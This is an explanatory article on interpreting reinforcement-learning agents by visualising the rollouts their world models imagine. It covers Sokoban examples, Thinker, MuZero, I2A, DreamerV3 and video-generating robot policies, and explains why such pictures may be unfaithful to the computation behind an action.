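# Interpreting an agent's plans by visualising its imagined rollouts

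## What an imagined rollout is and what a picture of one might reveal

An imagined rollout is a sequence of actions and predicted consequences that an artificial agent computes with a learned model of its surroundings, without yet acting in them. Researchers can turn many such sequences into images or sentences and show them to a person, in some systems before the agent acts. Most neural networks that choose actions show an observer little besides the action, whereas a rollout appears to show what the agent is about to do and the results it predicts. Whether an observer can rely on the rollout for this depends on several things that the picture does not show.

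### A box, a corner and two plans

The puzzle game Sokoban is a common test for planning. The player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, but the player can't pull boxes. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) points out that many moves are therefore irreversible. One mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable.

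Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. The state is the whole situation at one moment, here the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and player. An action is a move up, down, left or right. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures immediate success. The agent's policy is a function that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Its value estimate $v(s)$ is its prediction of the total future reward from state $s$, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

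A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. In the survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it as $p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and an action. They note that many researchers now use the term more loosely, for general-purpose simulators. The narrow sense is more useful for reading plans because it ties each prediction to something the agent might do. A rollout is the sequence produced by running the world model forward, using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls a sequence from the real environment a "trajectory".

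Suppose the player stands diagonally below and to the left of a box. The square to the right of the box is a target. The square above the box is a corner, with walls above it and to its left. An agent with a world model can try two plans in the model before it moves. The model predicts that stepping up and then right will push the box onto the target, while stepping right and then up will push it into the corner, where the player can never get behind it to push it out.

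A common way to compare the plans is by their rollout returns. The rollout return adds the discounted predicted rewards along a rollout to the discounted value estimate at its end. For two steps that gives

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 v(s_2).$$

Suppose a box on a target earns a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.97, and the agent's value estimate for the other three boxes is 2.5 in both cases. The plan that reaches the target has a return of 0 + 0.97 + 2.35 = 3.32, and the plan that ends in the corner has a return of 2.35. An agent that chooses the plan with the higher return steps up. A person who saw both rollouts as pictures would learn which way the box is going to move and that the agent had foreseen that the other plan ends in the corner.

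### What an ordinary policy network leaves behind

An agent without a world model can play the same position. Its network takes in the grid and outputs four probabilities, perhaps 0.9 for "up" and the rest spread over the other moves. An observer can tell from these which way the player will probably step, but the output doesn't include the corner. The network may avoid the corner only because similar pushes ended badly in training.

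Value estimates do not show which route an agent plans to take. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this for agents that learn a Q-value, an estimate of the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. In the paper's counterexample, the agent starts with two actions that lead to two different places. From either place, the better next action earns 2 and the worse one earns 1. The value at the start is 2 whichever way the agent means to go, so nobody can work out the route from the value. The proof depends on a tie between equally good routes, and it covers only what can be learned from values alone. Someone who also has a simulator of the environment can run the policy forward and watch what the agent does.

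But that run shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent expects. Yau and colleagues changed the training to also record, for each Q-value, a discounted tally of the future states that contributed to it. They compared these tallies with forward simulations in blackjack. The tallies showed that one agent, which had learned from a small, fixed store of past experience, overestimated its chance of going bust on the next card and so stopped drawing early.

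An agent can have a plan without producing a readable record of it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside a Sokoban network that has no world model. To read those plans, they had to train separate classifiers on the network's internal activity over 3,000 games. The classifiers identified, square by square, where the agent was going to push the boxes. An agent with a world model computes its predicted states as a distinct sequence in a known place, which makes them much easier to find.

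### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber described controllers with a separate predictive module as early as 1990. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) revived the design with modern neural networks and produced imagined game frames that people could watch.

Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of the game into a short list of numbers (32 for a car-racing game). This list is a latent state, the vector a world model uses to represent a situation, and people can't read it directly. A memory network predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and its own running memory. A controller with only 867 parameters converts the latent state and the memory into steering, acceleration and braking. The vision network also has a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. Ha and Schmidhuber could therefore feed the memory network its own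 predictions and render the result as a video of an imagined race. They called these sequences dreams, and readers of the online article can take over the steering inside one.

In a second game, based on the shooter *Doom*, the player has to dodge fireballs, and the controller learned to do so entirely inside the dream. In the real game, it then survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task. This is training-time imagination, meaning that the rollouts shape the policy, which afterwards acts without them.

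*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) brought attention to the idea that such pictures might explain an agent. Its agent learns to run rollouts before each move, and the paper lists as one advantage that a person can see the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The approach is still in use in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), which describes a single model that generates images of several candidate futures and compares them to guide its actions.

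### Legibility and faithfulness

A display is legible if a person can easily tell from it what the agent expects to do and what it expects to happen. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the agent's action.

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing dreams are easy to follow, but they largely fail to show how the agent chooses its actions. The controller computes each action in a single step, as a weighted sum of the current latent state and the memory, and Ha and Schmidhuber remark that it has no need to "plan ahead" or roll out hypothetical scenarios. The memory network's forecast does matter to the driving, since the average score was 906 with the memory and 632 without it. But the memory gives the controller only compact information about the next moment, while the video shows a long stretch of road that the agent never simulated in order to steer.

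Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had drawn a similar distinction for language models between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better with this display because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So neither a viewer's approval nor their improved performance can establish faithfulness.

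Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. That warning fits world-model agents well, because an agent may not act on its imagined rollouts even when people can see them. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful. Researchers have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

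### Four links between a picture and a conclusion

Any inference from a displayed rollout to the agent's behaviour depends on four links:

- The picture must represent the latent state.
- The rollout must influence the action.
- The world model must match the world.
- The viewer must read the picture correctly.

The decoded frames of the *Doom* dreams often show the wrong number of monsters. A viewer can't tell from the image alone whether the latent state encoded the wrong number or the decoder drew it badly. Ha and Schmidhuber's account suggests the latent state was wrong, in which case the picture is a fair rendering of a poor representation. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) compares predicted frames with real ones for a robot's world model, but this tests the decoder and the world model together, so a mismatch doesn't show which of them caused the error.

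A rollout can also be accurate and clearly drawn but have little effect on what the agent does. The agent that Weber and colleagues built runs one rollout for each possible action and passes them through a network that summarises them for the policy. The policy also receives input directly from the real observation, and the summarising network can learn to ignore whatever doesn't help. Weber and colleagues gave the agent a deliberately poor world model, whose Sokoban frames developed missing and duplicated figures after a few steps. The agent played about as well as before. They infer that it had learned to disregard the later frames. If so, a person watching those frames would have learned little about why it chose its moves. A simpler agent, which picked its moves by the rollout returns, failed badly with the same poor model.

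The same question is open for world action models, robot policies trained to predict future video as well as actions. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes one that skips the video prediction when it acts and stays competitive with versions that generate it. *GlanceWAM* (2026), however, reports a gain of 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks from generating future images while the robot works. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) calls the need for such images "still contested". Even when the display and the action agree, that doesn't prove the display influenced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make this point about driving systems that write out their reasoning. Every step of the text can fit the manoeuvre even if the system computes the manoeuvre without using the text.

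Errors about the world tend to grow along a rollout, because each prediction feeds the next. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately one world model drew the terrain of a platform game. Accuracy fell from 72.2% at one point in its rollouts to 61.3% eight steps later.

*Doom* is a more extreme case. Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the dream contained, and with almost none the imagined monsters never fired. A controller trained there survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. With much more randomness, the dream was harder (918 steps) and the controller did far better in the real game (1,092). The low-randomness dream predicts the game very badly, but a video of it would still be useful, because an engineer could see from the monsters standing about and never shooting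 what had gone wrong in training.

The viewer can also misread a rollout. Someone who sees only the Sokoban rollout that ends in the corner may conclude that the agent intends to put the box there, when the agent ran that rollout and rejected it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces related failures to users' poor understanding of the model's reasoning process, which is separate from how convincing the display is.

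Even with all four links intact, the picture may not show why the agent prefers one future to another. Chung and colleagues show four imagined Sokoban rollouts with the predicted return printed beside each, but say only that the agent followed one of them "likely due to its high rollout return". In the corner example, a human viewer supplies the reason from knowing that a box in a corner is stuck. The agent compared 3.32 with 2.35, and most of each figure came from the value estimate, a single number that doesn't appear in any frame. If faulty training had given the corner position a value estimate of 4, that plan's return would have been 3.76 and the agent would have pushed the box into the corner, but the pictures would have been exactly the same as before.

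## How agents produce rollouts and which ones can be shown

The agent in the corner example ran both rollouts before it moved and chose between them by their returns. But a rollout shown on a screen was not always used to choose a move. An engineer can run a world model alongside an agent that never uses one, or replay the kind of rollout an agent practised on during training, and the frames will look much the same.

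### Three origins of a displayed rollout

A rollout that a person sees has one of three origins:

- The agent consulted it before acting (decision-time planning).
- The agent's training used it, and the finished policy acts without it (training-time imagination).
- An observer generated it to explain or forecast the agent, which never received it.

Only a rollout that the agent consulted when choosing an action can have contributed to that action. A training rollout may help to explain the policy's tendencies, but it usually started from a different situation. An observer's rollout may be an excellent forecast, but the agent would have acted the same way without it.

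By this division, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* dreams are training rollouts and their racing videos are an observer's rollouts.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to forecast the next five moves of several Sokoban agents. Two of these, DRC (a recurrent network that behaves as if it plans) and IMPALA (an ordinary policy network), had no world model. For these two, the researchers produced observer's rollouts by training a separate world model alongside each agent and then running the finished policy inside it for five steps. The policy always took its most probable move and the world model was deterministic, so each position gave exactly one rollout. A policy that takes in images needs an image at every imagined step, so the world model has to predict complete observations. Chung and colleagues doubt that this would work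 for a self-driving car's camera.

### Thinker's imaginary steps

Thinker treats the world model as part of the environment. Between two real moves, the agent makes a series of imaginary moves in the model, and it learns how to use them by ordinary reinforcement learning. Chung and colleagues call a sequence of $K$ steps a stage, where $K$ is typically 20. The first $K-1$ steps are imaginary and the last is real.

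At each imaginary step, the agent outputs a move and decides whether to reset, and the model predicts the result of the move. If the agent resets, the model returns to the present real position, called the root, and the next imaginary step starts a new rollout. Otherwise, the next step continues the current rollout. The algorithm forces a reset when a rollout reaches a depth limit $L$ (5 in the main experiments), because a learned model may be inaccurate further ahead.

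Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a small case in which $K$ is 6, $L$ is 2 and the only moves are *a* and *b*. The agent imagines *b* and resets. It then imagines *a* followed by *b*, and the depth limit forces a reset. Finally, it imagines *a* twice. These five imaginary steps produce three rollouts, and the sixth step is a move in the actual game. At the usual settings, 19 imaginary steps allow three rollouts of full length and one of four steps, or more rollouts if the agent resets early.

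No hand-written rule determines which moves the agent imagines or how it picks the real one. Imaginary steps earn nothing and real steps earn the ordinary game reward, so training reinforces a way of imagining only if it leads to better real moves. (The researchers also tried a bonus for finding high-return rollouts. They reduced it to zero over the course of training and found that it made little difference.)

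The rollout return in Thinker is

$$g = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^n \hat r_n + \gamma^{n+1} \hat v_n,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted reward on reaching the $i$-th position and $\hat v_n$ is the value estimate at the last one. For a rollout that starts at the root, $\hat r_0$ is set to zero because that reward lies in the past. Every remaining term therefore carries one more factor of $\gamma$ than in the two-step formula for the corner example. With $\gamma$ at 0.97, which is also Thinker's setting for Sokoban, the plan that reaches the target scores 3.22 instead of 3.32 and the plan that ends in the corner scores 2.28 instead of 2.35. The order of the plans stays the same.

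The imagined positions form a tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for each move that the agent has tried. Thinker condenses this tree into a short list of numbers, the tree representation, which describes only the root and the position the agent has just imagined. For each of these two, the list contains the predicted reward, the value estimate, the move that led there and the probabilities that a base policy gives to the next moves. The base policy is a network trained to imitate the agent's real moves without any planning. The list also contains three statistics for every possible next move:

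- the mean return over all imagined positions reached through that move
- the maximum return over the same positions
- the visit count, meaning how often the agent has imagined the move, divided by $K$

The mean and the maximum can give conflicting evaluations of the same push. A push with one excellent continuation and several disastrous ones has a high maximum but a low mean.

For a game with four moves, the whole representation has 69 numbers, compared with 19,200 for a single 80-by-80-pixel colour frame of Sokoban.

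### The four rollouts and what the agent receives

Chung and colleagues published a picture of four Sokoban rollouts from a single stage. The rollouts start from the same real position, and in them the agent pushes different boxes towards targets. The world model generated every frame except two real ones. The agent then follows the third rollout for the next five real moves.

The agent chose each of those five moves separately. After each one, it began a new stage with 19 more imaginary steps, which the picture omits, and it could have changed course at any point. The picture also omits the part of the old tree beyond the move just made, which Thinker carries over into the new stage. The returns and visit counts in one stage can therefore include positions that the agent imagined in the stage before. Chung and colleagues found that carrying over the tree had little effect on performance,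 but a viewer who tried to reconstruct the returns and visit counts from the visible frames could get them wrong.

The agent does not receive the predicted images as input when it picks its real move. In the main experiments it receives the tree representation, the world model's latent state for the position it imagined last, and its own most recent actions and rewards. It also has a memory that can cover the last 40 steps, or two stages. Chung and colleagues say the latent state replaces both the true and the predicted frames, and suggest that this may be one reason why an agent without any planning sometimes beat Thinker on Atari games.

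If the four rollouts in the picture appear in the order in which the agent ran them, the agent followed the third rollout but had the latent state from the end of the fourth when it chose its move. Its memory didn't preserve the third rollout's latent states either, because it processes only the tree representation. By the time of the real move, the agent had only a set of numbers from the third rollout, such as its return and the visit counts along it. The latent states in that rollout had affected the choice only by influencing which moves the agent imagined next.

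The images can still affect the action indirectly. Thinker's world model consists of two recurrent networks. The first predicts rewards and images, and the second takes in those images and produces the value estimates and the base policy. An image of a box stuck in a corner can therefore lower the value estimate, which lowers the rollout return that the agent receives. But the second network also receives the starting position and the sequence of moves, and it can learn to disregard inaccurate images, so a viewer can't tell from the images how much they contributed to the decision.

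### MuZero's tree search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that reached superhuman play in three board games without knowing their rules in advance. MuZero also uses rollouts before it acts, but unlike Thinker, it chooses which moves to imagine with a fixed procedure, Monte Carlo tree search.

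Its world model has three parts. The first encodes recent observations into a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and a move. The third takes a latent state and outputs a value estimate and a prior, which is a probability for each move before any search. The search repeats a routine called a simulation 800 times per decision in board games and 50 times in Atari.

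Each simulation starts at the root and moves down through the part of the tree that earlier simulations have built. At each position it takes the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the mean return of the simulations that included move $a$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $P(a)$ is the prior, $N(a)$ is the move's visit count and $N$ is the total visit count for all moves at that position. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. When a simulation reaches an untried move, the algorithm uses the model to predict the new position and adds it to the tree. It then uses the rewards and the new value estimate to update the mean returns and visit counts back along the path.

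Suppose that after ten simulations "up" has nine visits, a mean return of 0.6 and a prior of 0.7, while "right" has one visit, a mean return of 0.5 and a prior of 0.3. The scores are 0.88 for "up" and 1.09 for "right", so the next simulation tries "right" even though its mean return and prior are both lower. Each further visit to "right" shrinks its bonus, so if its results stay mediocre, the search goes back to "up". Over many simulations, most visits go to the moves that keep doing well.

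MuZero chooses its real action from these visit counts, not directly from the returns. It samples each move with a probability proportional to $N(a)^{1/T}$, where $N(a)$ is the move's visit count and $T$ is the temperature setting. With 30 visits against 20, the more-visited move has a 60% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 84% chance at 0.25. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.25 during training. Always taking the most-visited move is also common, and Chung and colleagues did this in their 2024 comparison.

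Nobody could usefully watch 800 simulations per move, and most of them repeat one another because each adds at most one new position to the tree. A natural choice for a display is the path that starts at the root and follows the most-visited branch at each step. If the agent always takes the most-visited move, this path begins with the action it is about to take and continues with the replies that the search examined most. In the 2024 comparison, Chung and colleagues used the most-visited rollout as MuZero's plan because visit counts select the action and there were too many other rollouts to include. For Thinker, they used all the rollouts because there are only a few and no fixed rule identifies in advance which one the agent will follow.

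MuZero may not follow the most-visited path, because it searches again after every move and the next search may favour a different continuation. It checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, and a simulation can run past the end of the game. Training teaches the network to avoid moves that never occur, but nothing forbids them inside the tree. A viewer could therefore see an illegal move or play that continues after checkmate.

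Some rollouts may also be impossible to show as images. MuZero's model is value-equivalent, so its latent states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the scene. Chung and colleagues replaced this model with Thinker's world model to obtain images, so the rollouts they show come from a modified MuZero.

How much the search matters depends on the game. In Atari, the trained MuZero also played well with a single simulation, where the prior alone determines the action. A display of a longer search would then show many simulated steps that often lead to the action the network already favoured.

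### One rollout for each action

Weber and colleagues' imagination-augmented agent (I2A) also consults its rollouts before it acts. It always runs one rollout for each possible first action, usually five steps long in Sokoban. A small network called the rollout policy picks every move after the first. It learns by imitating the full agent, so that the imagined play resembles the agent's own.

I2A summarises its rollouts with a network called the encoder, which processes each one from its last step to its first. Visualising I2A's rollouts is very different from visualising Thinker's because the encoder takes the predicted images as input, so the viewer sees the same frames that the agent's network processes.

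Two further experiments indicate that the frames carry useful information. When Weber and colleagues replaced the world model with one that returned the current frame, the agent performed far worse than the full version. They also trained a version whose world model predicted images but no rewards, so the agent could learn about the future only from the images. This version did worse than the original at first, but came close to it after three billion steps of training.

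The fixed pattern helps a viewer by showing a forecast for each available move, including those the agent is about to reject. But only the first step is certain to match an option the agent has. The later steps come from a rollout policy, so they show how a simpler and more random player than the agent would continue. A five-step rollout also covers little of the game, since it shows only a push or two and the best agents took about 50 moves to solve a level. Weber and colleagues found that 15-step rollouts raised the share of solved levels from 85% to above 90%, but they kept to five steps because the longer rollouts were much slower.

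*Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a later I2A that draws several random samples from its world model at each step. Two displays made from the same position could therefore differ without either being wrong.

### Dreamer acts without dreaming

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples. It has a world model, a policy network called the actor and a value network called the critic. DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts only for training, not to choose its next move.

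Its latent state has two parts, a running memory $h_t$ and a description of the present moment $z_t$. The model updates the memory from the previous latent state and the previous action. It can then obtain the second part in two ways:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

When DreamerV3 acts in the world, it uses the real image $x_t$ to infer its latent state, so each new image corrects that state. To imagine a rollout, it guesses each latent state from memory alone and feeds that guess into the next step.

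In training, the imagined sequences start from situations in stored experience and run for 16 steps. At each step, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward. The critic's value estimates stand in for rewards beyond the sixteenth step. The algorithm then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher returns. None of this requires an image, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the actor learns from latent states, not pixels. The decoder's role in training is to make the latent states retain information about the scene.

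In deployment, Hafner and colleagues' agent samples each action from the actor "without lookahead planning". Its world model still tracks the current state but does not predict future ones. Any imagined rollout shown at that point is therefore an observer's rollout, generated for the viewer.

Such dreams come in two kinds that are easy to confuse, depending on whether the actions are supplied to the model or chosen by the agent's actor. Hafner and colleagues published predicted videos of a maze and a four-legged robot. For each video, they gave the model five real images and the full sequence of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames. These videos test how well the model predicts its surroundings, but they don't show what the agent intends to do. To forecast the agent's behaviour, an observer has to let the actor choose the imagined actions. In Oh's general procedure, the observer encodes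 a real observation, then alternates between sampling an action from the policy and sampling the next latent state from the model. For DreamerV3, this repeats at deployment the process used in training, with the same actor and world model. The resulting rollout may well predict the agent's behaviour, but the agent did not use it to choose its actions.

### Robot policies that generate video

In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) sort world action models into four designs, which differ in how they use video and what they leave for a person to see.

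| Design | How the policy obtains its actions | What a viewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Video first, then action | A video model generates a future, and a second network finds actions to bring it about | The video that the second network received |
| Joint generation | One model generates the video and the actions together | A video made alongside the actions |
| Conditioning on video features | The action network reads internal features of a video model that need not finish its video | No finished video, only features that need translation |
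| Video as a training objective only | The policy learned to predict video, but only its action branch has to run on the robot | No video from the computation that produced the action |

In the first design, the video model receives the current image $o_t$ and an instruction $l$, such as "put the cup in the sink". It generates the next $H$ frames, and a second network turns them into actions:

$$\hat o_{t+1:t+H} \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, l), \qquad a_{t:t+H-1} \sim q(\cdot \mid o_t, \hat o_{t+1:t+H}).$$

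The video is a direct input to the choice of action, so it clearly counts as a future that the agent consulted. Zhang and colleagues say the design is interpretable for this reason. Some versions first extract an intermediate quantity from the video, such as the gripper's position or each pixel's motion, and a display could show that too.

But the video isn't strictly a rollout, because a rollout predicts what follows from certain actions, and the video is generated before there are any actions. It shows a future that would satisfy the instruction, and the second network still has to find a way to reach it. The two networks can learn from different data, the video model from large collections of ordinary video and the action network from recordings of robots. A viewer who sees the cup land in the sink has seen the robot's goal, but can't tell from this whether the robot's actions will get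 the cup there. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in the video can mislead the second network.

In joint generation, a single model produces both the video and the actions, $(\hat o_{t+1:t+H}, a_{t:t+H-1}) \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, l)$. DreamZero and Cosmos Policy, two robot policies from 2026, work this way. Because the model learns the video and the actions together, they should tend to agree. The system computes the video before the robot moves, so the video provisionally belongs with the consulted futures. This is provisional because the formula allows the video to shape the actions, the actions to shape the video, or both to follow from something else the model has computed.

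The third design saves time by not generating full frames, which can take many rounds of computation. These policies instead extract features from inside the video model and pass them to the action network. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to check whether the policy is using information about the future or just a feature that correlates with the task. An observer could let the video model finish its video and show the result. This would still count as an observer's rollout, because the action network never received the finished frames, even though the video was generated from features the policy did use.

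Some models, such as Fast-WAM, use video prediction only as a training objective. The prediction task shapes the network during training, and engineers can then remove the video branch. If someone reattaches the branch to show what the robot "expects", the resulting video is also an observer's rollout.

### What a viewer misses

Thinker's 19 imagined positions fit on a page, but a person supervising an agent in real time couldn't study that many before every move. Showing everything MuZero imagines isn't feasible. Designers must therefore choose what to display, and each obvious rule for choosing leaves out something different.

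One rule is to show the rollout that the agent followed, which can be identified only after the agent has acted. This rule also leaves out the alternatives that the agent rejected. In the corner example, the viewer would see a box going to its target but couldn't tell whether the agent had foreseen the corner or never considered it. An agent that never considered the corner may push the next box into one.

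The rollout with the highest return can be shown before the agent acts, and for Thinker it is a good but imperfect guide to the next move. Chung and colleagues analysed 20,000 stages of Sokoban and found that, of the three statistics, the maximum return best indicated the agent's actual move. The agent did not always choose the top-ranked move, and it seemed to combine returns with visit counts. Selecting the rollout with the highest return also favours rollouts in which model errors inflate the return. Weber and colleagues observe that model errors make planning over-optimistic. If a model wrongly predicts that a box can pass through a wall, a rollout that relies on that error may have the highest return because of it. In the 2024 comparison by Chung and colleagues, a deliberately undersized world model did predict a box being pushed across a wall.

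Showing the most-visited rollout can give yet another plan. In the same analysis of Thinker, Chung and colleagues applied MuZero's rule for picking a move, with the temperature at 0.25, to searches that the trained agent had run. The rule picked the most-visited move more than 80% of the time, but only about half of those moves also had the highest return. Two accurate displays of the same search could therefore present different moves as the best. The figure may not hold for MuZero itself, because its search steers visits towards moves with good returns.

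Showing only the most-visited path also hides alternatives that the agent explored almost as often. If 26 of 50 simulations went through one move and 24 through another, the display shows the first and omits the second. Fewer simulations also support the later moves in the path. Of those 26 simulations, perhaps 11 continued with the same second move, four with the same third and one with the same fourth. The fourth frame would still look as definite as the first.

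When the model or the policy involves chance, as in DreamerV3, rollouts from the same starting point can differ, so showing just one means choosing among them. A robot may step left around an obstacle in one rollout and right in another. A viewer who sees only one will think the direction is settled.

A rejected rollout shown on its own can mislead too, as in the corner example. Thinker's agent produces such rollouts because it tends to reset only once a rollout has gone wrong. Chung and colleagues report that in *Breakout*, where the player has to keep a ball in the air with a paddle, the agent tries out different angles in imagination and sometimes misses the ball, but then plays skilfully in the actual game.

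## Turning internal states into images or sentences

Many agents' rollouts are sequences of latent states, which are vectors that people can't view directly as images or text. Another network has to translate these vectors into images or sentences, and that network makes errors of its own.

### One imagined step in DreamerV3

In DreamerV3, a network called the encoder infers $z_t$ from the memory and a real image, and the dynamics predictor guesses it from the memory alone. Drawing an imagined step takes two more components, which Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, describe before extending the agent. The sequence model updates the memory, and the decoder draws an image from the latent state:

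$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

DreamerV3 also uses the latent state to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Suppose DreamerV3 is playing the corner example and the player has just stepped right and now stands directly below the box. The encoder has computed $z_t$ from the real image. In imagination, the actor now picks "up", and the sequence model combines the latent state with this action to produce a new memory, $h_{t+1}$. There is no next image yet, so the dynamics predictor uses the memory alone to output a probability distribution, from which $\hat z_{t+1}$ is sampled. The decoder turns $h_{t+1}$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ into a picture, which should show the box in the corner.

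The next imagined step starts from the latent state $(h_{t+1}, \hat z_{t+1})$ and doesn't use the decoded image. If the latent state places the box in the corner but the decoder draws it one square too low, the rollout continues as if the box were in the corner, and the drawing error doesn't change the predicted rewards. An odd frame in a DreamerV3 video therefore doesn't prove that the forecast went wrong at that point.

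### What a decoder adds and leaves out

The decoder is trained to reconstruct real images from the latent states that the encoder computed from them. For an imagined state, it instead receives a $\hat z$ that the dynamics predictor produced without an image. Training pulls the predictor's output towards the encoder's, so the two should be similar one step ahead. Ten steps ahead, the memory has taken in ten steps of predictions, and the decoder may receive inputs unlike any in its training. Because its training targets were all real frames, it may draw a tidy board even for a latent state that matches no possible position.

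A decoder can also add detail when nothing has gone wrong in the rollout. Many image decoders learn by minimising squared error. Take a pixel that is either white (1) or black (0), and suppose that it is white in a fraction $p$ of the training images that share a certain latent state. If the decoder outputs $x$ for this pixel, its average error is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2,$$

which is smallest when $x = p$. With $p$ at 0.5, the decoder draws a grey pixel, and a viewer can see that something is unsettled. With $p$ at 0.95, it draws a nearly white one. An object that was usually present in such situations then appears in the picture, although the latent state has no information about whether it is present this time.

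A decoder can also make the opposite error and leave out something that the latent state contains. In an 80-by-80-pixel image of a ten-by-ten Sokoban grid, one square covers 64 of the 6,400 pixels. A decoder that fails to draw a box gets only about 1% of the image wrong, so training it on squared error does little to make it draw small objects well. The latent state may represent the box anyway, because predicting the reward depends on it, and the agent would then steer around a box that the viewer can't see.

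Engineers can narrow the gap by training the decoder on imagined states too. They start the world model from a point in a recorded episode, run it forward with the actions the agent took, and compare each decoded frame with the recorded one. This covers only plans that the agent has carried out. A competent Sokoban agent seldom pushes a box into a corner, so its decoder would get little recent training on the rollouts that the agent rejects.

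### World models with nothing to draw

A decoder can recover a scene only if the latent state still contains it, and MuZero's training doesn't require the state to keep that information. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes the training procedure, which takes a segment of a real episode and runs the model forward for a fixed number of steps. It then compares the model's rewards, values and choice of moves, but not images, with what really happened.

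MuZero is one of several agents whose success Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attributes to this kind of training. The principle builds on the Bellman update, which revises a value estimate by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right].$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, and $s'$ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if it produces the same updates as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

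If two Sokoban levels differ only in floor colour, every plan earns the same rewards in both and leads to positions of the same value. A model that gives both levels the same latent state still produces correct updates, so it is value equivalent, but no decoder could recover the colour from that state. If the set of functions also included one that equals 1 for a blue floor and 0 otherwise, the model would have to predict the colour to get that function's updates right. The information a value-equivalent model must retain therefore depends on the functions in the set, and MuZero's training supplies only those connected with reward, value and choosing moves.

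The same argument applies to details that matter more to a viewer than floor colour. For example, an agent might have been checkmated by a queen in one chess position and by a rook in another. No plan can earn any reward from either position, so the model can represent both with a single latent state meaning roughly "lost". A decoder would have to draw a typical checkmate or a blend of several from that state, so the viewer might see a queen when the model had predicted only a defeat.

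Value equivalence allows this loss of detail but doesn't require it, and a network with spare capacity may keep much more than it needs. But Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what helps planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites earlier results in which value-equivalent models outperformed conventionally trained models of the same capacity. In such cases, leaving out detail may help the model work well, even though it makes the model harder to draw.

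### What researchers found in MuZero's latent states

How much MuZero discards in practice is an empirical question. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to visualise its latent states. The researchers trained MuZero on tasks small enough to plot all the latent states together, rather than decoding individual states into pictures.

De Vries and colleagues used MountainCar as their main example, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, describe the whole situation. The researchers gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers and projected it into three dimensions. Early in training, all the latent states lay in nearly the same place. As training went on, they spread out into a curved surface, stretched in some parts and squeezed in others, that preserved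 much of the real grid of positions and velocities, even though MuZero was not trained to recover it.

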